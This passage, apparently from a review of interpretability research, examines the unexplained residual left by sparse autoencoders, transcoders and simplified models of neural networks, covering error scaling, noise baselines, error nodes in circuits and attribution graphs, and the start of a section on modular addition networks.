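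One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction and would have led an analyst to overestimate the network. It matched the original closely on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but spread too much over others, and the simplification removed that weakness. Good agreement on one kind of new data therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on another.

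Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD test on somewhat larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained these on Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time and tested the results on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models agreed less with the originals on these unfamiliar languages than on Java. Agreement did not clearly drop on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, possibly because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket.

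The drop was small when the model was predicting spaces and Java keywords, which the surrounding characters largely determine, and larger when it was predicting closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. Its importance was much less visible in averages over all characters and heads.

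The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the results don't show how large the gap would be in a modern language model. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might reduce the gap. But Friedman and colleagues note that SVD would still discard a feature that is present in the data but accounts for little of the variance.

Some researchers compare the problem to early studies of the retina, which used simple images such as bars and grids. Later experiments with natural images found neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Experiments with bars and grids could not have revealed what these neurons do, even if a model accurately predicted the neurons' responses to those images.

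## Can the unexplained part be predicted?

If the residual of a fitted model contains structure, a second model should be able to predict part of it. Researchers test this by fitting the second model to the residuals from some inputs and scoring its predictions on others. Most of these tests are on SAEs, whose error falls as the dictionary grows but seems to level off above zero.

### Error that larger dictionaries leave behind

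Gao and colleagues measured this levelling off in GPT-4. Part of the error followed a power law, in which each doubling of the dictionary removes the same fraction. A power law alone would bring the error ever closer to zero, but their curves fitted much better when they added a constant. For a dictionary of n latents with k active at a time, the FVU is

FVU = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k).

The constant B(k) falls slightly as k rises but does not depend on dictionary size. With k = 64, the fitted values give an FVU of about 0.40 for 65,536 latents, 0.31 for 1 million and 0.26 for 16 million. The constant contributes 0.19 to each, so at 16 million latents it makes up most of the error.

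Gao and colleagues were not sure that there should be a constant at all. An experiment on artificial data shows that Gaussian noise in the activations, the explanation mentioned in the first section, could produce such a curve. Shi and colleagues report that doubling the size of a dictionary trained on Gaussian noise lowered its error by only about 3%, compared with about 16% for activations from GPT-2 small. Error from noise would therefore look almost constant over the range of sizes that researchers can train, but so would error from anything else that a sparse dictionary learns very slowly.

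The constant is also an extrapolation. An infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the true error must eventually fall below any fixed level. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the constant as a description of the fitted curve beyond the measured sizes, not as proof that some error is irreducible.

### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark looked for structure in the SAE error. They used publicly available SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma SAEs came from Gemma Scope, which covers every layer of both Gemma models.

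The researchers ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded roughly the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted their regressions to a random 150,000 of the remaining 247,000 or so activations and tested them on the rest. Since the activations had fewer than 5,000 dimensions, there was little risk of overfitting. But because the split was random, the test activations came from the same passages as the training ones, so the results don't show how well the regressions would work on new texts.

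One regression predicted the size of the error (its squared length) from a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Its R² was between 0.70 and 0.95, but lower in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation, the number of active latents or the identity of the token, did much worse in most layers.

A weighted sum can predict a squared length when the error is made up of separate features. Suppose the error consists of two perpendicular features that the dictionary lacks, one with strength 3 whenever it is present and the other with strength 2. The squared length of the error is 9 with only the stronger feature, 4 with only the weaker one and 13 with both. Three times the first strength plus twice the second gives exactly these values. The prediction gets worse if the strengths vary or the directions overlap, but we would still expect a high R² if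 the error consisted mostly of nearly perpendicular features that the SAE had not learned.

Another regression predicted the whole error vector, using a separate weighted sum for each dimension. Its R², averaged over the dimensions, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. Errors were less predictable for larger dictionaries and for those with more active latents. In the example with two missing features, this R² would be 1, because the error is the activation's projection onto the plane of the two features, which is a linear function of the activation.

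Engels and colleagues say that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues point out that this figure comes from averaging over dimensions, which can give a different number from the share of the error's total variance that is linearly predictable.

Uniform shrinkage would be a trivial explanation for the regression result, but it is not the main one. If an SAE returned every activation slightly too small, the error would be a scaled-down copy of the activation and easy to predict. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. But if shrinkage were the main cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5. Errors in the strengths of individual latents could still contribute.

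Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on a token by a constant also gave a good estimate of a larger SAE's squared error on that token. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same words in the same contexts as smaller ones, which would be unlikely if each SAE's error were an accident of its own training.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error vector that the regression predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". They measure the nonlinear error by adding the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction and calculating the FVU of the sum. This gives the nonlinear error as a share of the activation's variance, not of the error's variance.

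Among dictionaries with a similar number of active latents, larger ones had less linear error but roughly the same nonlinear error. This comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, two middle layers for which Gemma Scope has many SAEs. In four layers nearer the beginning or end of the models, the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat as dictionary size increased, but there were too few SAEs to be sure.

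For layer 20, they fitted a curve to the total FVU, which Shi and colleagues give as 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. The FVU falls from about 0.31 with 16,384 latents to 0.22 with a million. The curve's constant was higher than the nonlinear error, so the researchers inferred that some linear error would remain however large the dictionary became. They therefore divided the total into error from features that a larger dictionary would learn, linear error that would remain, and nonlinear error.

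One test of whether the two kinds of error differed used an SAE with 16,000 latents, whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear. A new SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for one trained on the nonlinear error. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents from each new SAE and used them to predict where the latents would activate. Its predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear error. The size of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation.

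All three differences suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but the first two are small. A sparse dictionary still explained 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error, so this error does not look like pure noise. However, dictionaries can explain some of the variance of noise too, so comparing this figure with the result for random vectors of the same covariance would make it easier to interpret.

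The nonlinear error also affected the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with SAE reconstructions, which raised the cross-entropy loss, and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each removed a share of the increase roughly proportional to its size, though the linear error may have had a slightly larger effect. This test compares the effects of the two parts of the error, whereas Gurnee had earlier compared the effect of the whole error with that of random changes of the same size.

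The researchers kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a slower search for a good combination of the same number of directions. This reduced total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. Earlier parts of the network were more helpful. SAE reconstructions of the preceding layer's output, and of the attention and feed-forward outputs that go into layer 20, each predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The SAE reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted 50%, but this is partly circular because the nonlinear error is defined by subtracting that reconstruction.

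### What the error could consist of

There is independent evidence that large dictionaries miss features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but *Resurrecting the Salmon* recounts that researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the model's largest dictionary. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of that dictionary's 34 million latents were in use. A fault in training can therefore leave features unlearned even when the dictionary has room for them.

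In their review, Shi and colleagues list other possible contents of the residual:

- features too rare for the dictionary to learn well
- dense components, which a few directions cannot represent
- errors in the strengths of features that the dictionary has learned
- curved features, which one-dimensional directions only approximate

Published figures for "dark matter" measure different things and can't be converted into one another. In an SAE study of Claude 3 Sonnet, up to 35% of the variance was unexplained. In a different, 18-layer model, 39% of the weighted influence from input to output passes through error nodes. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers judged that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

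Engels and colleagues interpret their split by modeling the error as the sum of unlearned features, a dense component, and mistakes that the SAE introduces when it estimates the features it has learned. They suggest that the linear error consists mainly of the unlearned features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error mainly of the introduced mistakes. Simple examples show that either attribution can fail.

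A mistake that the SAE introduces can be linearly predictable. For example, the ReLU SAE discussed earlier reduces the strength of each feature by 1. Suppose a feature is absent from half of the inputs, has strength 5 in a quarter of them, and has strength 10 in the rest. The SAE has the right direction but returns strengths of 0, 4 and 9, so its errors are 0, 1 and 1. A linear regression on the feature's strength predicts these errors with an R² of about 0.82, even though no feature is missing. The SAEs in the study use later designs that mostly avoid this fault, but any mistake that grows with a feature's strength would be partly predictable.

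Conversely, an unlearned feature can produce nonlinear error. In an earlier example of superposition, one number stores the difference between two rare features. Suppose an SAE has learned the first feature, which it reads from positive values, but not the second. Its error then consists entirely of the second feature. A linear regression on the number predicts only about half of the error's variance, because the number also varies with the first feature. The other half would count as nonlinear error, although adding one direction to the dictionary would remove it.

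Engels and colleagues tested their interpretation on artificial data. They used the SAE's reconstructions as stand-ins for activations, since each is a sum of known directions, and passed them through the SAE again. They deleted latents to imitate unlearned features, added Gaussian noise to the stand-ins to imitate a dense component, and added Gaussian noise to the new reconstructions to imitate mistakes introduced by the SAE. They then estimated the amount of each kind of noise from the regressions and compared the estimates with the amounts they had added.

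| Noise that the researchers added | Correlation with estimated dense component | Correlation with estimated introduced mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| To the activations | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| To the reconstructions | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method can therefore distinguish noise in the activations from noise in the reconstructions, at least for this kind of data. But the noise was random by design, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when an SAE's mistakes depend systematically on the activation, as in the ReLU example. It also couldn't show whether the dense part of a real activation is noise or a structured quantity that takes many directions to represent.

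The method also failed on a different set of artificial data. The researchers built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated an SAE by leaving some directions out. They added no noise, so unlearned features were the only source of error, and the regression should have explained all of it however many features were missing. Instead, some of the variance stayed unexplained, and this share was largest when the number of missing features was in the middle of the range. Engels and colleagues suspect that random directions imitate language model features poorly, but the result still shows that a sizeable nonlinear error can arise without noise or introduced mistakes.

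### Curved features as an alternative

Curvature might also explain why error remains in large dictionaries. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that activations lie on curved surfaces. An SAE that combines a few directions approximates each small region of the surface with a flat one. The gap between the two grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the point where they touch.

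Zaher and colleagues analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Only six layers, three in each model, had dictionaries of enough different sizes to estimate the constant. Within each model, the constant was larger in layers whose activations had more curvature and more dimensions. They call this evidence suggestive, which is fair given that it comes from only six layers.

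Clearer evidence comes from an experiment that varied curvature and the number of dimensions independently across 150 artificial surfaces and trained SAEs of five sizes on each. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat surfaces almost perfectly. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in the error left by the largest dictionary, compared with 23% for the number of dimensions alone. The number of dimensions explained 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell as dictionary size increased, and curvature explained 9%. A sparse dictionary can therefore leave persistent error even when the data contain no noise.

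However, a larger dictionary can keep reducing the error that curvature causes. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, and an SAE represents each one using one of seven evenly spaced directions. The average squared error is about 6.5% of the squared radius. With 70 directions, it falls to 0.07%. On surfaces with many dimensions, the error can fall so slowly that it looks constant. Zaher and colleagues measured the error at the largest dictionary size they trained, and they leave open whether it would persist in an infinitely large dictionary.

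If features are curved, the shrinking part of the error becomes harder to interpret too. Engels and colleagues attributed it to features that larger dictionaries go on to learn. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses the best way to divide an SAE's latents between common and rare features, and shows that most of them may go to finer approximations of the common ones. For example, suppose a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, and the error on each feature is proportional to the number of its latents raised to the power −0.2. A dictionary with ten times as many latents would then find only about four times as many features. Part of the drop in error would come from closer approximations of features that the smaller dictionary had already found.

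*The Geometric Wall* is not an independent replication of the earlier study, because both use Gemma Scope. Zaher and colleagues note that the amount of training in this collection varied with dictionary size. Some of the apparent constant could therefore reflect how long the larger SAEs trained, and so could the near-constant nonlinear error. Both studies examine models released in 2024, so newer and larger models may behave differently.

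### Dictionaries trained on medical text

If linear error consists largely of unlearned features, an SAE that specialises in one subject should leave less of it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* tested this with JumpReLU SAEs trained on layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. It compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text.

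The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance, and the size and direction of their error were less predictable from the activation. This fits the view that general-purpose dictionaries leave out specialised features that a linear regression can detect. Part of the gain may come from training the SAEs on the kind of text the comparison was designed for.

The paper describes the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but it also reports a higher nonlinear FVU, which is a share of the activation's variance. Both can be true if the total error shrank but the nonlinear part did not. For example, if a general SAE leaves 40% of the variance unexplained and a regression predicts half of that, the nonlinear FVU is 20%. If a medical SAE leaves only 25% unexplained but the regression predicts a tenth of that, the nonlinear FVU is higher, at 22.5%.

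The researchers conclude that a specialised SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its subject requires. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the conclusion assumes that any unlearned feature would leave error that a linear regression can predict. In the example of two features in one number, a missing feature leaves error that a linear regression only half predicts.

### The second model needs a model class too

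In all of these studies, "nonlinear" means that a particular linear regression failed, not that the error is random. In the two-bit example from the first section, the residual of the additive regression depended only on whether the bits agreed. A second additive regression, fitted to that residual, would have an R² of zero, because the first had already captured everything an additive model can. Adding the product of the two bits to the second regression would raise its R² to 1, so whether the residual looks like noise depends on the model fitted to it.

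Allowing every possible function would not show whether the error is noise, because anyone who has the SAE can calculate its error exactly from the activation. A sufficiently flexible model could learn this calculation and score close to 1, even for an SAE with random weights. Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem with unrestricted alignment maps, which can match almost any algorithm to a network.

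A useful test therefore has to restrict the second model, and this restriction is another assumption about what structure looks like. The second model also leaves a residual that might be predictable, and fitting a third model would leave the same problem.

Researchers can still learn something at each step if they report which models they tried and which inputs those models received. Engels and colleagues fit linear regressions on the activation of one token at one layer. When they instead used reconstructions from earlier parts of the network, they could predict some of what had been left as nonlinear error. Adding earlier tokens to the regression might predict more of the SAE error, since Lubana and colleagues found that these tokens can explain much of an activation's variance. If it did not, that would rule out a linear dependence on those tokens, but not a nonlinear one.

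## Does the unexplained part change what the network does?

A regression can show that a residual has structure, but not whether the rest of the network uses that structure. Even a residual that no one can predict might determine the output. To test whether the residual affects the output, researchers change it and run the rest of the network. The simplest test removes the residual, as in the substitution used to compute the loss-recovered score. Researchers can also restore a residual after removing it, or swap in the residual from another input.

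With language models, researchers usually measure the effect by the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. If the original model gives token t the probability P(t) and the altered model gives it Q(t), the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)),

summed over all tokens that could come next. It is zero if the predictions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible and a substitution changes their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 50% each. The divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19.

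### Random errors of the same size

Almost any change to an activation alters the network's predictions a little, so a KL divergence is hard to interpret without a baseline. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared the effect of replacing each activation with its SAE reconstruction to the effect of replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. If SAE errors behaved like random noise, both replacements would change the predictions by about the same amount.

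Gurnee ran this test on GPT-2 small with 2 million tokens of text, changing one layer at a time. For SAEs trained on the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The smaller gap is unsurprising, because an attention output is only one layer's contribution to the residual stream.

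Gurnee controlled for the length of the vectors and found that shrinkage did not account for the gap. The gap could also have arisen because SAE errors on neighbouring tokens were similar and added up, whereas independent random errors would partly cancel. To test this, he changed only the 32nd token of each passage. The damage was smaller overall, but at that token the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as the random point. The same was true at the next token, except in one layer.

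The whole distribution of divergences was higher for the reconstructions, so a few extreme cases did not cause the difference either. But when Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap in one layer tended to have a large gap in other layers too, although he found no obvious pattern in which tokens these were.

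Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and that reducing squared error further might not make them more faithful. This conclusion depends on a random point being a fair comparison.

### Which noise is the right comparison?

Gurnee's random points were isotropic, meaning they were equally likely to lie in any direction. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so an isotropic vector has on average 1/768 of its squared length along any one direction. A random error of length 20 would typically change a given feature by about 0.7. If an SAE missed a single feature of strength 20, its error would also have length 20, but it would change that feature by the full 20. Isotropic noise may therefore be an unusually mild kind of error.

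Experiments on GPT-2 small support this. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took real activations from early in the network and gradually moved them in various directions. The output barely changed at first, in some tests until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees, and then it changed quickly. Isotropic noise had much less effect than noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moving towards another real activation had the most effect.

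Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that the network corrects small errors. In superposition, features interfere with one another, so a network would benefit from ignoring changes in a feature that fall below some threshold. A random change spreads over many features and might stay below the threshold for all of them. A move towards another real activation concentrates the change in fewer features, so it crosses a threshold sooner. But Heimersheim also warns that the explanation may be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces.

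That comparison was also flawed, as Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Moving from an activation x towards another activation y gives (1 − t)x + ty, where t is the fraction of the distance covered, so halfway there, half of x is gone. The measured effect therefore combines adding new features with removing old ones, whereas an SAE error doesn't necessarily remove the original activation like this.

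Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two unrelated activations and added it to the original. They called this a mixture, and made one version from real activations and another from random vectors with matching covariance. Over about 2 million tokens, both mixtures had less effect than moving directly towards another activation, but more than isotropic noise. The two mixtures had almost the same effect, which suggests that much of the earlier advantage of real activations came from removing the original. Heimersheim has since said he is less confident in the earlier result about directions.

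When Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment, they confirmed that SAE errors did much more damage than isotropic noise. The damage from the mixtures was generally closer to that from SAE errors, and in layer 6 it was nearly the same. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* summarises this work as showing that the effect disappears with a better baseline. That is too strong, because the match varied considerably between layers and Heimersheim and Mendel had not tested SAE errors.

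SAE errors do more damage than isotropic noise, which is unrelated to how activations normally vary. The difference is much smaller on average when SAE errors are compared with mixtures, which represent typical changes in the directions activations do vary in. A claim that SAE errors are "worse than noise" is therefore incomplete without a description of the noise.

An SAE error that matches the mixture baseline can still be harmful, because the divergence it causes is the same whatever it is compared with. The error could also be meaningful. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features, some with negative strengths. An SAE error made up of several missing features could have an effect similar to that of such a difference.

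Some changes do more damage than a mixture of the same size. Researchers have since tested directions for specific concepts, such as English versus Mandarin, in six newer models including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that these directions had more effect than mixtures of them. The same error could therefore look unusually harmful or not, depending on whether the analyst compares it with isotropic noise, a mixture or a single-concept direction.

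Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, whose training minimises the change in the model's predictions instead of the squared error alone. These SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors that have little effect on those predictions. When the researchers lengthened the errors without changing their direction, the divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations in that layer were about 82 apart on average.

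Some of what an SAE misses may not be in the residual. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations by combining SAE latents. They moved real activations in small steps towards real, random or artificial targets and recorded the step at which the last layer changed fastest. The average was 41 steps for real targets and 52 for random targets with matching covariance. It was 50 for artificial targets made of latents with realistic frequencies, and 43 for those that also copied the angles between latents. The network therefore seems to respond to relationships between latents that a list of their strengths leaves out. The artificial activations also lacked the pronounced plateaus found around real ones, and SAE reconstruction error explained little of that difference.

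### Removing error nodes from a circuit

Researchers can find out what the residual contributes to a particular task, which average damage doesn't show, by including the residual in the circuit for that task. In sparse feature circuits, a method by Marks and colleagues, each SAE latent is a node and each SAE error vector is an error node.

The method estimates a node's importance by replacing its value on one input with its value on another. For example, the prompt "The girls that the assistants hate" needs the plural verb "go", but with "girl" it needs "goes". If swapping a node's value between the two prompts shifts probability from one verb form to the other, the node is important. Because there are too many nodes to swap one at a time, the method uses gradients to approximate the effect of each swap and keeps the nodes with the largest estimated effects.

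Researchers used this task to study what SAE errors do in Gemma 2 2B. They replaced every node outside the circuit with its average over the dataset, then measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb. Their faithfulness score was 1 if the circuit did as well as the full model and 0 if it did no better than a model with every node replaced by its average.

A circuit of roughly 1,000 nodes scored 0.83 on average across about 50,000 prompts. But some scores were far outside the 0 to 1 range, because the full model had almost no preference on those prompts and the calculation divided by a number close to zero. When the researchers kept only the 16,433 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right verb, the average dropped to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on many of the others.

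They then removed the residual-stream error nodes at the final token, in every layer except the last two, by replacing them with their averages. The score fell to 0.13. It fell much less when they removed the error nodes of attention and feed-forward layers. No small group of neighbouring layers was responsible for the drop, but removing the errors from layers 11 to 18 alone reduced the score to about 0.3.

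Next, the researchers tried to repair the damage without putting the errors back. They had expected restoring a single latent for plural subjects, in layer 18, to be enough. It was not, but restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised the score to roughly 0.8. One explanation is that the network computes these features over several layers and the SAEs capture them only once they are complete, so the partly computed versions end up in the errors of earlier layers.

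The repair is also consistent with other explanations, because it gives the later layers the correct values of important latents regardless of what the missing errors contained. The errors could have held complete features that the SAEs never learned, or duplicates of features that the model also represents elsewhere. The researchers acknowledged that a successful repair could not prove their explanation.

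A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the errors carry no information about the verb and only keep activations within the range the later layers normally receive. Removing them would then break the computation as any unfamiliar input would. The researchers replied that swapping in error nodes from the other version of a prompt made the model more likely to choose the other verb form. If the errors only kept activations in a normal range, errors from a similar prompt should work equally well and leave the preference unchanged. The commenter agreed that this weakened the objection but thought both effects could be present. The commenter also suggested testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, which the researchers had not done.

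The choice of replacement value matters here as well. Averaging an error node keeps whatever is common to all the prompts, while setting it to zero removes that too. When the researchers removed errors from a few neighbouring layers at a time, zeros did more damage than averages. The errors therefore probably contain something useful for the whole task as well as information about each prompt, although zeros also put the network in a less familiar state. (Pessimal ablation, a stricter method, uses the most damaging values it can find.)

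The researchers also trained linear probes on the errors, using statements such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia". The probes predicted properties such as who was speaking and whether the statement was true, and also the XOR of two properties. At first, probes on the SAE errors were more accurate than probes on the reconstructions or the full activations, as if the SAE had separated useful information from everything else.

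This advantage was an artefact of how the probes were trained. The first probes used the AdamW optimiser with its default settings, which can be sensitive to the size of the inputs. The errors were only about half as long as the activations. Logistic regression with a standard penalty improved the accuracy of all the probes, and those trained on the full activations became the best. The errors still contained information about the labels, but there was no longer evidence that probes worked better on them than on the full activations.

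### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Larger-scale circuit analyses usually use transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a sparse set of features, so it can replace the layer. In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

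Replacing all the feed-forward layers at once is a severe substitution test. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced the feed-forward layers, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The original model had predicted the next token correctly on all of these prompts but with less than 80% confidence, so small changes could easily alter the answer. Accumulated errors cause some of these changes, because each layer's transcoder receives activations that earlier substitutions have distorted.

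To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues record the error in each feed-forward layer's reconstruction, which is the difference between the true output and the reconstructed one, and add it back as a constant. They also hold constant the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the others, and the scaling factors used in normalisation. The resulting local replacement model matches the original's activations and output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the match holds only for that input, because the errors are specific to it.

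Suppose a layer computes 3a and the fitted model computes 2a. At a = 1, the model's error is 1, so the analyst adds 1, and 2a + 1 gives the correct output of 3. At a = 2, the same formula gives 5 instead of 6. The match at a = 1 is not evidence that the fitted model is right, because adding the error would make any model match there.

An attribution graph represents this local model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and each arrow represents the direct effect of one node on another. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so each error is a starting point in the graph, like an input token, even though earlier activations determine it in the original network.

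Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Both use the absolute sizes of the effects, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come directly from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens through features alone.

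For example, suppose an output depends on a chain of three steps, and 10% of the input at each step comes from an error node. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73. With six steps, completeness would still be 0.9, but replacement would fall to 0.53, leaving almost half of the influence on the output unexplained.

Ameisen and colleagues publish graphs that illustrate this difference. In one pair for the same prompt, the cross-layer transcoder and separate transcoders for each layer had almost equal completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but the cross-layer transcoder had a higher replacement score (0.61 versus 0.37). Separate transcoders tend to create longer chains because they represent a feature that persists through several layers as a new feature in each one. Shorter chains are easier to read, but they may hide steps that the original network takes.

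The graphs that people read are also much smaller than the full ones. Ameisen and colleagues remove less influential nodes and then count them as unexplained. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the graph produced by the default setting had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

More recent figures for another model are similar. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base that differed in how they chose which features to activate. They used each transcoder to compute attribution graphs for the same 100 prompts.

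| How the transcoder chooses features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| TopK, same number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK, shared across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| TopK, shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Between 38% and 42% of the influence on the output began at error nodes. This is close to the 39% for Anthropic's 18-layer model, but the models, prompts and dictionaries differ, so the similarity doesn't establish a general rate. There were also large differences between layers that the averages don't show. With the same number of features in each layer, the unexplained variance was at most about 12% in the first few layers and under 4% in the last, but over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

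The JumpReLU transcoder left the most variance unexplained but had the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes around error nodes. The score therefore depends partly on how many features the graph contains.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that an analyst could get a perfect score by using all the network's original neurons as features. The neurons reproduce each feed-forward layer exactly, so the graph would have no error nodes, but it would be too large to understand. The paper also compared transcoders with smaller sets of neurons on 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 units active. The Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

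The share of influence from error nodes also doesn't measure how much damage removing them would cause. Because the scores use absolute values, two errors with opposite effects both count in full, even if they cancel. And removing the errors would change which features are active later in the network, while the graph describes only the features active in the original run.

### When the error changes too

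Treating errors as constants makes a graph less reliable for predicting what would happen if a feature were stronger or absent, because changing a feature in the real network usually changes the later errors too.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured how much the SAE error matters when predicting the effect of an intervention on one feature. Combining the exact new values of the later SAE features with the SAE error from before the intervention gave a mean error of 0.269 in the predicted effect. Using the SAE error from after the intervention instead reproduced the effect almost exactly. The standard graph's predictions of the feature values were less accurate, but combined with the old SAE error they gave a mean error of only 0.084.

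More accurate feature values can give a worse prediction because strength sometimes moves between the features and the residual. Suppose a latent switches on only above 5.5, and an activation has a strength of 5 along its direction. The latent is off, so the whole 5 is in the residual. If an intervention raises the strength to 6, the latent switches on with a value of 6 and the residual falls to 0. Adding the correct new value to the old residual gives 11, which counts most of the feature twice. Leaving the latent at its incorrect value of 0 gives 5, which is much closer to the true strength of 6. This explanation fits the paper's finding that adding newly active features to the standard graph's predictions made them worse.

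Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The effects differed more in later layers, especially in size. The researchers suspect this is partly because the local model keeps the normalisation factors fixed.

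The graphs were still informative about which features affect which others. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use attribution graphs to generate hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original network, where the unexplained part can also change.

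## What was found in the unexplained parts of modular addition networks?

Modular addition is a simple enough task that researchers can return to the parts of a network that earlier analyses left unexplained and work out what they do. Adding two numbers modulo p means dividing their sum by p and keeping the remainder. With p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Researchers usually choose a prime number for p and train a small network to predict the answer. There are only p² input pairs, so they can test an explanation on all of them.

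### Why sines and cosines suit the task

Suppose the numbers 0 to 6 are arranged around a circle. Adding two numbers modulo 7 then means adding their angles, and full turns don't matter, just as multiples of 7 don't. A network has to score every possible answer c, and a suitable score is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus (7 in this example), and the whole number k is called the frequency. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

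A single frequency separates the right answer poorly from the wrong ones. With p = 7 and k = 1, the best wrong answers score 0.62. Adding a second wave with k = 2 raises the right answer's score from 1 to 2, while the best wrong answers drop to 0.40. With p = 113, a single wave gives some wrong answers a score of 0.998, whatever its frequency, so a network benefits from combining several.

### The frequencies that mattered

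Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. The transformer had four attention heads followed by a feed-forward multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 ReLU neurons. It soon memorised its training pairs but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on these rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

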